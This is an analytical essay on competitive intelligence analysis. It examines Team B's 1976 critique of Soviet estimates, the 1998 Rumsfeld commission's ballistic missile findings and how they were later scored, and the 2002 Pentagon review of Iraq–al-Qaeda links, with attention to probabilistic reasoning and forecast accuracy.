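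Growth in Soviet spending had already slowed. In 1982, CIA analysts concluded that it had averaged about 2 per cent a year since 1976. The agencies had previously estimated 4 to 5 per cent, so they had missed the slowdown too. Over six years, annual growth of 4.5 per cent adds about 30 per cent to a budget, compared with about 13 per cent for annual growth of 2 per cent. Team B was right that the agencies had badly underestimated how much the Soviet Union spent, but it could infer little from this about how fast spending would grow.

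### When missing evidence counts

Team B's oddest reasoning was about submarines. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the US nuclear force for the Soviet Union to attack, because it could not find them. One worry was that Soviet scientists might learn to detect them by some means other than sound. Garthoff reports that US intelligence had found no sign that the Soviets were developing such a method, and that Team B considered this absence ominous when it should have been reassuring.

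Finding no evidence of something tells analysts more if they would probably have found evidence had it existed. Suppose they start with a 30 per cent chance that a secret detection programme exists. If they would pick up signs of a real programme 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower that chance to about 8 per cent, because (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.08. If they would pick up signs only 10 per cent of the time, it should fall only to about 28 per cent. Finding nothing is therefore little reassurance when surveillance is poor, but it still gives analysts no reason to think a programme is more likely.

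Silence can be evidence of a secret programme when it is more likely with the programme than without it. If Soviet physicists had published steadily on detecting submarines and then all stopped in the same year, an analyst would have reason to suspect that the state had classified their work. Garthoff reports no such reason for Team B's alarm.

The missile gap dispute had already shown that analysts could draw opposite conclusions from the same lack of activity. The Soviet Union largely stopped testing intercontinental missiles for a long period in 1958 and 1959. Air Force intelligence thought the missile was finished and being deployed, while the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the engineers had run into trouble. Either could explain the pause, but rapid deployment would also have produced launch sites, and satellites found only a handful in 1961.

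Team B had a fair complaint about submarines. The estimators were unusually confident about what Soviet scientists would achieve over the next ten years, and finding no programme in 1976 could not justify that confidence. The team could have asked them to lower their confidence and list the signs that would change their minds. The threat did not arise, as the estimators had predicted.

### A better process and a worse number

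The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had preferred the technical panels to the one on Soviet objectives. But the missile-accuracy panel's challenge made the official figure less accurate.

Analysts usually measure missile accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target inside which half the warheads land. When the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1974, the agencies thought this radius was about 470 metres at best. After the panel's challenge, their estimates generally assumed about 400 metres. Soviet records in Podvig's study give 650 metres for one of the three missile types and 700 for the other two. The agencies had therefore already overestimated Soviet accuracy by about 200 metres, and the revision increased the error by about 70 metres.

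The 70-metre difference matters because, for a warhead of a given explosive power, the threat to a hardened missile silo is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the radius. If the true figure was 700 metres, the consensus estimate of 470 metres overstated that threat by a factor of about 2.2, and the revised estimate of 400 metres overstated it by a factor of about 3.1.

A sensible procedure will sometimes give a worse answer, so this does not show that constructive argument is harmful. It does show that such argument cannot make up for missing data. The panel's own spokesman had admitted that nobody had data on the guidance systems of two of the newest missiles. The people involved also remembered the underestimates of the 1960s, so they were readier to believe that the current figure was too low than too high. Garthoff himself, relying on American reviews, wrote that the agencies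 tended to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. But Kataev's records suggest that the agencies had not underestimated the accuracy of at least the first missiles with independently aimed warheads.

### How much Team B changed later estimates

In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of these missiles. US intelligence estimated their accuracy at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners put it at 350 to 400. Even the Soviet figures may overstate the missiles' accuracy, because they came from test flights of about 6,300 kilometres. A real attack would have covered 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres, and errors usually grow with distance.

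Garthoff attributes the agencies' overestimates of the late 1970s to these tests, which seemed to go better than expected, and not to Team B's "unproven assertions". Podvig believes that Team B did influence the estimates, on both missile accuracy and Soviet intentions. They may both be right, because the agencies changed their accuracy figures twice. The first change, from 470 to 400 metres, concerned missiles already in service, and tests of later versions do not obviously explain it. The second, to below 300 metres, concerned the new versions, and Garthoff's explanation fits it well. Podvig thinks the first change was minor in itself and became important only in combination with the second. The dates do not settle the matter, since the agencies issued their 1977 estimate in February 1978, after the new tests had begun.

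The two historians disagree less about Soviet intentions. Podvig points to the 1977 estimate, which described the Soviet goal as being able to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Garthoff thinks Team B encouraged the military intelligence chiefs and made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious and equivocal, but did not change the estimates significantly.

Pipes claimed much more. When he joined the staff of the National Security Council in 1981, he found that the estimates written since 1976 "in every respect excelled" those his team had criticised. Stoertz, who had led Team A, agreed that later estimates were better and gave the outsiders some of the credit for the estimates' closer attention to Soviet doctrine. The National Institute for Public Policy, which reprinted parts of Team B's report in 2025, still credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet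 threat. The institute also writes that official assessments of Soviet programmes had become divorced from reality by the late 1970s. That was true of the assessments of modernisation, but they overstated it, whereas Team B had complained that official estimates understated the threat.

### Team A's own errors

The CIA's *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (1989), an internal review, compared the agencies' projections with what the Soviet Union built. Every estimate from 1974 to 1986 substantially overstated how fast the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with new ones, even in the projections that assumed a low level of Soviet effort. In 1975, for instance, the agencies predicted that it would replace over 90 per cent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 per cent.

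The review also examined 17 weapon systems that the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970. The predicted dates were too early for ten, accurate for six and too late for one. If errors in either direction had been equally likely, the chance of a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would have been about 1 per cent. The real chance was higher because the same analysts made the forecasts from the same assumptions, but the split still points to a bias. In one of the worst cases, the agencies expected a new heavy bomber in 1978, and it arrived in 1988.

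The CIA reviewers gave several reasons. The agencies had misunderstood what the Soviet military needed, Moscow slowed some programmes to comply with arms control agreements, and others ran into expensive technical problems. Analysts had also failed to foresee the missile build-up of the late 1960s and then used it as their guide to future deployment, but the Soviet Union never came near that pace again.

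The agencies accurately projected the number of Soviet missiles and bombers throughout the 1970s, when arms control agreements capped those totals. Their ranges for the number of warheads also contained the true figure from 1970 to 1977, though in the middle of the decade this was partly luck, because two errors cancelled out. They expected about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviet Union deployed, and they greatly overestimated how fast it would deploy new missiles. From 1978 to 1985, according to Garthoff, even the low end of their range was too high.

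The estimates began to overstate the pace of Soviet modernisation in 1974, in the same estimate that the president's advisory board had called seriously misleading for understating the threat. The bias therefore predated Team B, which demanded an upward correction when the estimates of pace already needed a downward one. The ten-year forecasts of 1974 and 1975 could not be checked in 1976, but an even-handed search of older estimates would have turned up overestimates as well as the famous underestimates. In the late 1960s, for example, the agencies had said the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 7,000 anti-missile launchers. It then agreed to a treaty limiting them, which was later tightened to allow each side 100.

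The agencies' most serious mistakes concerned the "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy most American missiles in their silos. According to a 1981 estimate, a well-executed strike could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of them. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991. The agencies also greatly overrated the strength of Soviet silos, which they thought could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or far more. The strongest were built for 1,500, and about 40 per cent of all silos were built for 150 or less. Podvig does not link the mistake about silos to Team B.

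The agencies eventually corrected some of this. In 1985 they revised their accuracy figure for one of the improved missiles from about 220 metres to about 390, close to the figure in Soviet records. The CIA reviewers recommended that every year's estimate include a comparison with all the projections of the previous ten years, because small annual adjustments can hide a long drift. They also suggested basing high and low projections on specific political or economic events, which would have made the projections conditional estimates that readers could test.

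### What Soviet leaders wanted

Team B's main question was how Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war, which counting bombers does not answer. Pipes has his best defence on this question, because the agencies themselves accepted that Moscow had never embraced mutual assured destruction. They also wrote, in a list of agreed points published by the State Department, that the Soviet Union did not seek a lasting balance between the two systems and was continually trying to increase its power.

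Later testimony supports Pipes on some points. The main source is a 1995 study by BDM, a Pentagon contractor, which compiled interviews with former Soviet officers, analysts and defence officials. Burr and Savranskaya published the study with a summary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The interviews confirm that the Soviet Union sought nuclear superiority, especially in the number of intercontinental missiles. Official doctrine held that the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war, and the leadership was willing to use any weapon it had if NATO attacked.

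Team B also deserves credit for its reading of Soviet pre-emption, which means striking an enemy who seems about to attack. Team B wrote that Soviet leaders believed they should be ready to strike first if war appeared imminent. According to Burr and Savranskaya, pre-emption was never part of official doctrine, but it remained an option until the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. American officials had come to play down the danger. The BDM researchers thought this was a serious misjudgment, because the United States might have provoked a Soviet strike in a crisis.

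However, the interviews contradict Team B's central claim that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. The Soviet Defence Ministry concluded in a 1968 study that the country could not win even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, officers briefed the leadership on an American attack that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. A general who was present recalled that Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise. Official doctrine was that the country could survive, but the interviewees said nobody in the leadership believed it.

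This evidence also weakens an argument Pipes made in 1986. He noted that Brezhnev first publicly called nuclear war unwinnable in January 1977, just after the news of Team B broke, and suggested that the publicity had taught Soviet leaders to tone down their boasts. That may explain the change in their public language, but it cannot explain a secret study from 1968 or Brezhnev's alarm in 1972.

The interviewees explained the drive for superiority differently, saying they had feared that the United States was preparing a first strike and trying to keep its lead. They saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos were lightly protected and close together, and concluded that the missiles must be meant for striking first, since they would not survive an attack. Team B had inferred aggression in much the same way from the size of Soviet missiles and the strengthening of Soviet command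 posts, though both sides explained their own weapons by fear.

Testimony of this kind is imperfect evidence, because memories fade and defeated officers have reason to describe their plans as defensive. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded by its findings on the arms industry's influence. Documents would be stronger evidence, and those Podvig used support the testimony. They describe a dispute around 1970, known as the "small civil war", over whether to keep missiles that could be used only in a first strike because they would not survive an attack. The leadership chose stronger silos and multiple warheads so that it could retaliate. But the two bodies of evidence overlap, because Podvig used the papers of Kataev, who was also interviewed for the study.

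Podvig's documents also vary in how well they separate the rival explanations. He emphasises how much the Soviet Union spent on protecting its missiles, building mobile ones and improving its warning systems. A country that wanted only to retaliate would do these things, but so would one that hoped to fight and win. The guided warhead that Soviet engineers were developing in the late 1970s is more useful for telling the two apart. It would have greatly improved accuracy, which a country planning to destroy American silos would want. The Soviet Union considered deploying it but did not. Cost or technical trouble could have been the reason, but the decision is still easier to explain if a disarming strike was not the goal.

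Overall, the evidence supports Team B's view that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and prepared to fight a nuclear war, but not its further claim that they expected to win one and would use their strength to challenge the West directly. Team A's judgment that Soviet leaders did not expect to gain a war-winning capability was closer to what the interviewees described, and the State Department's dissent was even closer.

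### The missing "Team C"

Team B warned that within ten years the Soviet Union might feel strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly with military force. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament and making unilateral concessions. Garthoff concluded that "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'" had been needed in 1976.

His criticisms suggest where such a team might have begun, though he did not set out a programme for it. Both teams argued about how ambitious the Soviet Union was and paid too little attention to how far it was reacting to the United States. The United States had added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers in the five years before 1968. The Soviet Union then added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972, in a build-up that critics called unprecedented.

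A third team could also have asked whether the weapons served the interests of the people who built them. Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet arms manufacturers delivered more weapons than the armed services requested, and that officials resisted cutting missile production because it would cause unemployment. Some evidence of this was visible from outside the Soviet Union, which in the mid-1970s deployed three new types of multiple-warhead missile at almost the same time. Podvig attributes the choice largely to the need to satisfy rival design bureaus and to keep down the cost of converting silos. A programme driven by industry would explain this wasteful duplication much better than a plan to win a war or a wish for a secure deterrent.

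No one in 1976 could reasonably have been expected to predict Gorbachev, but a third team could have asked what Soviet leaders would do if their economy could no longer support their armed forces. Team B had all but ruled out that possibility, and Team A treated economic weakness mainly as a limit on Soviet ambitions rather than a reason Moscow might one day abandon them.

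## The Rumsfeld Commission, 1998: what could happen and what will happen

In November 1995 the US intelligence agencies predicted that no country beyond the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states in the next 15 years. This was the main judgment of National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) 95-19, published during a fight over national missile defence. President Clinton and his allies in Congress used the estimate to justify opposing early deployment, as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat*. Some members of Congress who wanted missile defence accused the agencies of slanting the estimate to suit the White House.

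### The 1995 estimate and its reviewers

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), compared the estimate with standards that former intelligence officials had published. GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) objected that the drafters had worded the main judgment as if it were 100 per cent certain, while admitting substantial uncertainties elsewhere. The drafters had also left critical assumptions unstated, including that no country would sell an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and that developing one required about five years of flight tests. They recorded 12 dissents, mostly technical, but explored no alternative futures.

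GAO also compared the estimate with two from 1993 and found no contradictions among their judgments. The 1993 estimates discussed unwelcome, unlikely outcomes more often, so much of the apparent change in the agencies' view was a change of emphasis.

Congress also ordered an outside review, led by Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence. His panel's report, which the CIA released as *NIE 95-19* (1996), rejected the charge of political influence but called the estimate "politically naive". The panel said managers had let analysts rush a document that was bound to cause a political dispute. It also thought it was foolish not to have considered Alaska and Hawaii more fully. GAO pointed out that parts of Alaska are only about 5,000 kilometres from North Korea.

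The panel also found that the drafters had used two different standards. They had dismissed ICBMs from new missile powers because they judged the technology too hard, so they hardly discussed motives. They accepted that a country could fire cruise missiles from ships near the coast, but dismissed that threat because they saw no motive for it. The panel wanted a "Red Team" of inventive people to keep looking for ways a threat could emerge sooner. Gates specified in his Senate testimony, *Intelligence Analysis on the Long-Range Missile Threat to the United States* (1996), that its members should come from outside the agencies.

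Despite these faults, the panel thought the agencies were probably right. It judged that a developing country was unlikely to build its own ICBM before 2010, even with foreign help, and thought the case for this was stronger than the drafters had made it. China had needed more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India more than 15 to develop a satellite launcher. A country that bought the parts would still have to make them work together.

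### Nine commissioners and six months

Congress had arranged another challenge before this verdict arrived. The law that ordered the Gates review also created a commission to assess the missile threat afresh, according to Cerniello in *Rumsfeld Panel Releases Report on Missile Threat to U.S.* Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, chaired the commission. One of its nine members, Paul Wolfowitz, had advised Team B, the commission's forerunner.

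Richard Garwin, a physicist on the commission, described its work in *What we did* (1998). Republican leaders in Congress nominated six members, and Democratic leaders nominated Garwin, the arms control specialist Barry Blechman and General Lee Butler, a former commander of US nuclear forces. The commission first met on 14 January 1998 and delivered a classified 307-page report on 15 July.

The agencies gave the commissioners access to all the available intelligence. In *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat* (1999), the record of an event at the Heritage Foundation, Rumsfeld recalled some 200 briefings by more than 300 people. Whenever the members began to disagree, they called for more briefings. The rules allowed dissenting footnotes, preferably backed by two members each, but nobody submitted one. Rumsfeld valued unanimity because the public could read only a short summary, and a secret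 report by a divided panel would have been easy to dismiss.

Garwin signed the report even though he opposed the missile defence system then under development, so the commission's unanimity deserves more weight than that of Team B, whose organisers had picked members for their sombre views. But the commission mostly asked what was possible, and people can often agree on that while disagreeing about what is likely.

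### Working back from the missile

Analysts usually project a missile programme forward from what they have observed of it. Garwin explained that the commissioners instead began by asking what a country would need in the 1990s to acquire a long-range missile, and then asked which facts supported or contradicted the idea that it had such a programme. Engineers from rocket companies advised them on the remaining steps.

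The *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998) of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States emphasises what it calls inputs, such as foreign technology, hurried construction and the money a country will spend on hiding its work, which can reveal a programme before any test flight does. The commissioners wrote that assessments based only on what was known had run two to eight years behind the real programmes and had missed some entirely.

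The commissioners also changed two assumptions. The 1995 estimate had called foreign assistance a "wild card", but they treated it as normal. They also no longer expected long warning, because a country content with a few inaccurate missiles could skip most of the testing that American and Soviet engineers had done, or test on another country's territory. North Korea had apparently flown its No Dong, a missile with a range of 1,300 kilometres, only once before deploying it.

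The No Dong was good evidence against the assumption of five years of flight tests. It was weaker evidence about ICBMs, because it has a single stage and a much shorter range. An ICBM has to drop its spent stages in flight and protect its warhead from the heat of re-entry. The Gates panel had found that countries that solved these problems needed many years and numerous flight tests. The commissioners called the American and Soviet history irrelevant, because the new missile powers had lower standards and more help. The disagreement about speed depended largely on how much time the lower standards and extra help would save.

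Their method also took intent for granted. One of their three guiding questions was whether "a power intent on posing a ballistic missile threat" could obtain what it needed and conceal the work. They could answer that without knowing how many powers had that intention or how long those powers would keep it.

### Five years from a decision

The commission concluded that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision to acquire such a capability", and Iraq within ten. It added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. In its detailed section on Iraq, the commission counted the ten years from the lifting of United Nations controls.

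This conditional estimate differs from the probability of a missile within five years. In an invented example, a country that decides to build an ICBM has an 80 per cent chance of having one five years later, and no chance of having one sooner. There is a 30 per cent chance that it decides in 1998, and a further 30 per cent chance that it decides between 1999 and 2003. The chance that it has a missile by 2003 is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, and the chance by 2008 is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent.

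A reader who remembers only "five years" may think the chance of a missile by 2003 is 80 per cent. But the commission's statement is consistent with either a 5 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of a decision in 1998, and the chance of a missile by 2003 would be 4 per cent in the first case and 72 per cent in the second.

The commission's warning that a foreign decision to build a missile could go unseen was useful even without these probabilities. Under a Clinton administration plan known as "3+3", the United States would decide in 2000 whether to deploy a missile defence by 2003. If it chose to wait, it would remain three years from deployment. If it then discovered a foreign decision three years late, with two years left before the missile was ready, the defence would arrive a year after the missile. The commissioners were right to ask officials to review plans that relied on long warning.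 But to decide how much to spend on closing that gap, officials also needed to know how likely the foreign decision was.

### "Could" beside "likely"

On 31 August 1998, six weeks after the commission reported, North Korea tried to launch a satellite on a Taepo Dong-1 rocket. The attempt failed, but the rocket had a third stage that US intelligence had not known about. Many commentators took the launch as confirmation of the commission's warning.

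Robert Walpole, the national intelligence officer responsible for missile estimates, replied for the agencies two weeks later in *Speech by Robert D. Walpole* (1998). He accepted that the commission's scenarios were possible. He said the biggest difference in method was that the agencies "must attach likelihood judgments" to their projections, while the commission did not. He listed the outright sale of a missile among his own possibilities, but thought Russia and China were unlikely to allow it.

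The two sides also disagreed about particular countries, and the commission was not always the more alarmed. Both took North Korea's programme seriously. Walpole thought Iran was well behind North Korea, while the commission had judged them about level. But he thought Iraq was further along in some ways than the commission did.

A year later the agencies tried to give readers both kinds of estimate. *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), their public version of a new NIE, listed missiles that countries "could" develop alongside those they were likely to develop. The agencies projected that by 2015 the United States would most likely face ICBMs from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq, in addition to those of Russia and China.

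The new estimate also changed the point at which a missile counted as a threat. Earlier estimates had used deployment, when a missile enters regular service. The new one used the first successful flight test, on the reasoning that a country might use even one tested missile to threaten the United States. This was defensible, but it brought the projected threat forward by a few years without any change in the foreign programmes. Readers who compared the new dates with the old ones could easily conclude that those programmes had sped up.

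The drafters noted that some analysts inside the agencies thought the prominence of "could" gave too much credence to developments that might prove implausible. In *Prepared Testimony by Robert Walpole Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing* (1999), Walpole attributed the objection to one agency, without naming it.

The passage on Iraq supports the objection. Most analysts believed that Iraq could test an ICBM with a light payload in a few years if it began work at once, though they considered this less likely than a later, larger missile. Greg Thielmann, who had directed the State Department's intelligence office for strategic and proliferation issues, complained in *Rumsfeld Reprise* (2003) that readers would notice "in a few years" but miss that nobody was predicting such a test. The light payload would also have been too small for a nuclear warhead. Cirincione (1999), in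 *Ballistic Missile Threat Evolves*, called the estimate as a whole sober and balanced, but he too saw a "Rumsfeld effect" as analysts struggled to cover every possibility while still telling policymakers what was most likely.

### The record in 2003, 2010, 2017 and 2026

| Country | 2003 | 2010 | 2017 | Official assessments, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | No ICBM test | Taepo Dong-2 launches in 2006 and 2009 had failed | First successful ICBM tests, in July | 10 or fewer ICBMs, rising to 50 by 2035 |
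| Iran | No ICBM test | No ICBM test, but a successful satellite launch in 2009 | No ICBM test | No ICBMs; could develop one by 2035 if it decides to |
| Iraq | No ICBM; the US-led invasion removed the government | No ICBM | No ICBM | Not among the missile threats listed |

The figures for North Korea's present and future force come from *Golden Dome for America* (2025), a one-page chart by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The wording on Iran is from the agencies' 2026 threat assessment, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence named Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan as the countries developing missiles that put the United States within range.

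The 1995 prediction came true. By 2010, when its 15-year period ended, no new country had a missile that could reach the contiguous United States, and North Korea did not successfully test an ICBM until 2017. This does not justify the prediction's certainty, since the outcome would also have fitted an estimate that there was an 85 per cent chance of no such missile. The Gates panel's version, that such a missile was unlikely before 2010, was just as accurate and better reflected the uncertainty.

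The 1998 finding is harder to score. None of the three countries had tested an ICBM by 2003, and none had tested one successfully by 2010. For Iraq the condition was never met, because the United Nations controls were still in force when the invasion began. It may never have been met for Iran either, since US intelligence was still writing in 2026 about what would follow "should Tehran decide". For North Korea, the answer depends on when it decided to build an ICBM. The agencies believed by 1994 that it was seeking one, and from then it took about 23 years. But North Korea suspended long-range tests in 1999, and the missile it flew in 2017 was a new design, so a defender of the commission could date the real decision to around 2012 and call the five-year estimate exactly right.

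That flexibility weakens the finding. Nobody outside the North Korean leadership knows when the decision was made, or whether there was a single decision. If a missile appears late, a defender of the finding can claim that the decision came later too. The commission could have prevented this by naming signs that would show when to start counting, such as tests of a particular kind of engine.

The 1999 estimate has a mixed record. It predicted that North Korea would test the Taepo Dong-2 that year unless politics delayed it, but the first launch came in 2006. It also predicted that North Korea would pose an ICBM threat by 2015. By then North Korea had put a satellite into orbit with a rocket of intercontinental range but had not flown an ICBM, so the prediction was about two years early. The estimate correctly predicted that Iran would try a satellite launcher by 2010. It also said Iran would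 probably have an ICBM by 2015, which Iran did not.

The drafters recorded a split among analysts about Iran, and the split proved more useful than the combined judgment. Some analysts thought Iran was very likely to test an ICBM before 2015, some thought it more likely than not, and some thought it less likely than not. The last group came closest to what happened, though one outcome cannot show that they reasoned best. The more sceptical analysts were also closer on Iraq.

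Most of the agencies' errors came from expecting weapons too early. In 1999 the Intelligence Community admitted that its 1994 forecast had put North Korea's first tests years too early, although it had also underestimated what the Taepo Dong-1 could do. During the Cold War the agencies had likewise expected new Soviet weapons too soon. The commission criticized the agencies for being too slow to see threats coming, which was true of the No Dong but not of their forecasts of long-range tests.

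### Whether the commission made a forecast

On the report's fifth anniversary, Thielmann called it "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". He had a stake in the dispute, because he had worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, the only part of the intelligence community to dissent publicly from the new consensus. Elsewhere in the article he wrote more carefully that, by 2003, the commission had been wrong about whether these countries intended to build ICBMs, about how fast they could build them, or about both.

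Garwin had already answered this kind of criticism in 1998. He wrote that the commission had judged these countries capable of posing a threat within five years if they gave the work high priority, funded it fully and made good use of foreign help. It had not said that a threat would emerge in that time. He therefore considered the differences with the 1995 estimate "more apparent than real". Garwin is right about the wording of the main finding, and on that point Thielmann's verdict is too harsh.

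But other parts of the summary encouraged readers to take the finding as a forecast. The commissioners wrote that North Korea and Iran each placed a high priority on threatening US territory and were "even now" pursuing the missiles to do it. They closed by saying the threat was not distant. A reader who believed both passages would reasonably conclude that the five years had already begun, and expect missiles by about 2003.

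The commissioners did not always keep to their own distinction between what could happen and what will happen. At the Heritage Foundation in 1999, Blechman explained that the five years ran from a decision, not from the date of the report. Moments later he said that events since the report seemed to "bear this projection out", particularly in North Korea. It is unfair to count a rocket launch as confirming a conditional finding if the absence of a launch would only have left it untested.

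Later claims that the commission was right face the same difficulty. After a leak suggested that North Korea could fit a nuclear warhead to a long-range missile, the Lexington Institute, a pro-defence research group, published *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions*. The commentary said the commission's findings had held up remarkably well, but conceded that the threats had taken more than 15 years to mature. North Korea's tests in 2017 strengthened the case that the commissioners had worried about the right country. They did not support the impression of urgency that had made the report famous, and the 1995 drafters had never denied that a missile might come after 2010.

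The commission did better at exposing assumptions. It was right that a new missile power might deploy weapons after very few tests, and that countries such as North Korea, Iran and Pakistan were helping one another. It also noticed that a 2,500-kilometre missile would give Pakistan the technical basis for one with a much longer range. The agencies left Pakistan off their list of potential ICBM threats in 1999, and Gabbard included it in 2026. But Thielmann reported in 2003 that none of the commission's other routes to an early threat, such as missiles launched from ships, had materialised.

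Thielmann's most useful argument is that decision makers need to know what is probable more than what is theoretically possible. He noted, for example, that the agencies' emphasis on new missile powers made it hard for readers of the 1999 estimate to see that the agencies expected the total missile threat to fall by thousands of warheads as Russia's arsenal shrank.

### The effect on missile defence

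Congress had not asked the commission whether to build a missile defence, and its report did not recommend for or against one. But on the day it appeared, two leading Republicans on defence, Floyd Spence and Curt Weldon, cited it as a reason to commit to one. The *New York Times* columnist William Safire wrote that the country no longer had several years to build a missile defence. Garwin answered in the same newspaper that even the potential threat did not justify the planned system. He argued that an attacker could hide a warhead inside a large balloon, or pack a missile with biological bomblets that would separate before an interceptor could reach them.

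Clinton postponed a decision on deployment in 2000. George W. Bush announced in 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the 1972 agreement that restricted missile defences, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Thielmann attributed much of this to the commission, but he also recognised the influence of North Korea's launch in August 1998. The Republican majority in Congress had wanted a national missile defence before the commission existed. The report probably sped up a policy that already had strong support, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the launch.

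The first interceptors entered service in 2004, 13 years before North Korea flew an ICBM. Supporters can reasonably call this prudent preparation for a threat that did arrive. Critics can answer that the United States had more time than the commission's readers thought, and could have used some of that time to develop a better system or keep the treaty. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the system now has 44 long-range interceptors and is designed to stop only North Korean missiles.

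In May 2025, President Trump announced a far larger system, called Golden Dome and initially priced at $175 billion. There was no formal National Intelligence Estimate on the threat, according to PISM, a Polish research institute. The public had the Defense Intelligence Agency's chart instead, which listed 60 Iranian ICBMs for 2035. The accompanying text said that Iran could develop a usable ICBM by then if it decided to pursue one. The Washington Times (2026) quoted that condition, but also wrote that by 2035 Iran "will field 60 long-range missiles".

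## Iraq, 2002: a second reading of the intelligence made inside the Pentagon

By 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, who had chaired the missile commission, was defence secretary. His deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, had served on the commission and had earlier advised Team B. That summer Wolfowitz had three officials reread the intelligence on Iraq and al-Qaeda. They described a much closer relationship than the CIA did, and later inquiries supported the CIA's assessment. In the same months the intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate of Iraq's weapons that was badly wrong, and nobody organised a comparable challenge to it.

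### Three officials and a briefing

Two of the three worked for Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defence for policy. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Feith had set up a small team to study terrorist networks and the states that backed them. He named it the Policy Counter Terrorism Evaluation Group in January 2002, but by the end of April it had only one member. *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007), a formal defence of the work by the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, gives this history and points out that the Office of Special Plans, which press reports usually blamed, did none of the work.

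Christina Shelton, an analyst on loan to Feith's office from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), had come to the subject separately. She found a 1998 CIA report mentioning that Osama bin Laden had asked for and received training from an Iraqi service. She urged military intelligence to circulate the underlying reports to all the agencies. A senior analyst there objected that the information was old, that it might not be true, and that "putting it out there would be playing into the hands of people like Wolfowitz". Only the first two objections were good reasons to hold the reports back.

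In July 2002 Wolfowitz told his special assistant to prepare a briefing for Rumsfeld, and Shelton and the last member of Feith's team joined in. They were to reread existing reports without assuming that Iraq's secular rulers and Islamic extremists would never cooperate. Changing one assumption to see if the evidence looks different is a normal technique of alternative analysis. But Shelton's preparatory memo, "Iraq and al-Qaida: Making the Case", argued that the agencies already had enough evidence to find Iraq complicit in al-Qaeda's terrorism. A DIA analyst who checked the memo's 26 points disagreed with more than half of them.

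The officials briefed Rumsfeld on 8 August and George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, on 15 August. On 16 September they briefed Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff. They reported more than a decade of contacts, several areas of cooperation and a shared interest in weapons of mass destruction. One slide described a "mature, symbiotic relationship".

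They also suggested that Iraq might have coordinated with al-Qaeda on the attacks of 11 September. Their evidence was a Czech report that Mohammed Atta, the lead hijacker, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague in April 2001. All three versions of the briefing listed the meeting among "known" contacts, although US intelligence had been sceptical of it since the spring. The wording of the finding changed with the audience. Rumsfeld read of "one indication" of coordination. The drafters added "possible" for readers outside the Pentagon, so Tenet read of "one possible indication". Hadley and Libby, at the White House, read of "some indications of possible" coordination, which also changed one indication to several.

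### The case against the CIA

Rumsfeld, Hadley and Libby also saw a slide about "fundamental problems" in the agencies' work. Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat who investigated the briefing with his party's committee staff, reproduced the slide and answered it point by point. His account is partisan, but it relies heavily on findings that senators of both parties had approved.

According to the slide, the agencies were demanding the kind of proof a court would want. That would have been a serious fault, since analysts have to judge what is probable. But Levin's *Report of an Inquiry into the Alternative Analysis* (2004) pointed out that the CIA's main paper on the subject, from June 2002, was deliberately "aggressive". A senior official had told its drafters to stretch the evidence as far as it would go, and they had left out only reports that were both uncorroborated and of doubtful reliability.

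Another complaint was that Iraq and al-Qaeda would have hidden any relationship, so "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Like Team B's argument about Soviet submarine detection, this justified being less sure that there was no relationship, but it did not justify believing there was one.

The most useful objection was to the assumption that secularists and Islamists would not cooperate, because that assumption could be checked, and the CIA had checked it. According to Levin, the agency had reports that Saddam Hussein saw Islamic extremism as a threat to his rule, and one report that he had tried to stop young Iraqis joining al-Qaeda. Captured al-Qaeda members gave inconsistent accounts of cooperation. The CIA's analysts therefore expected mistrust but did not rule out limited deals.

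The briefers left the slide out when they met Tenet because, Feith explained, its critical tone might have distracted from the substance. The omission was courteous, but the person best placed to answer the criticism never saw it. Tenet learned only in February 2004 that the White House had received the briefing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Unit Skirted CIA on Iraq*.

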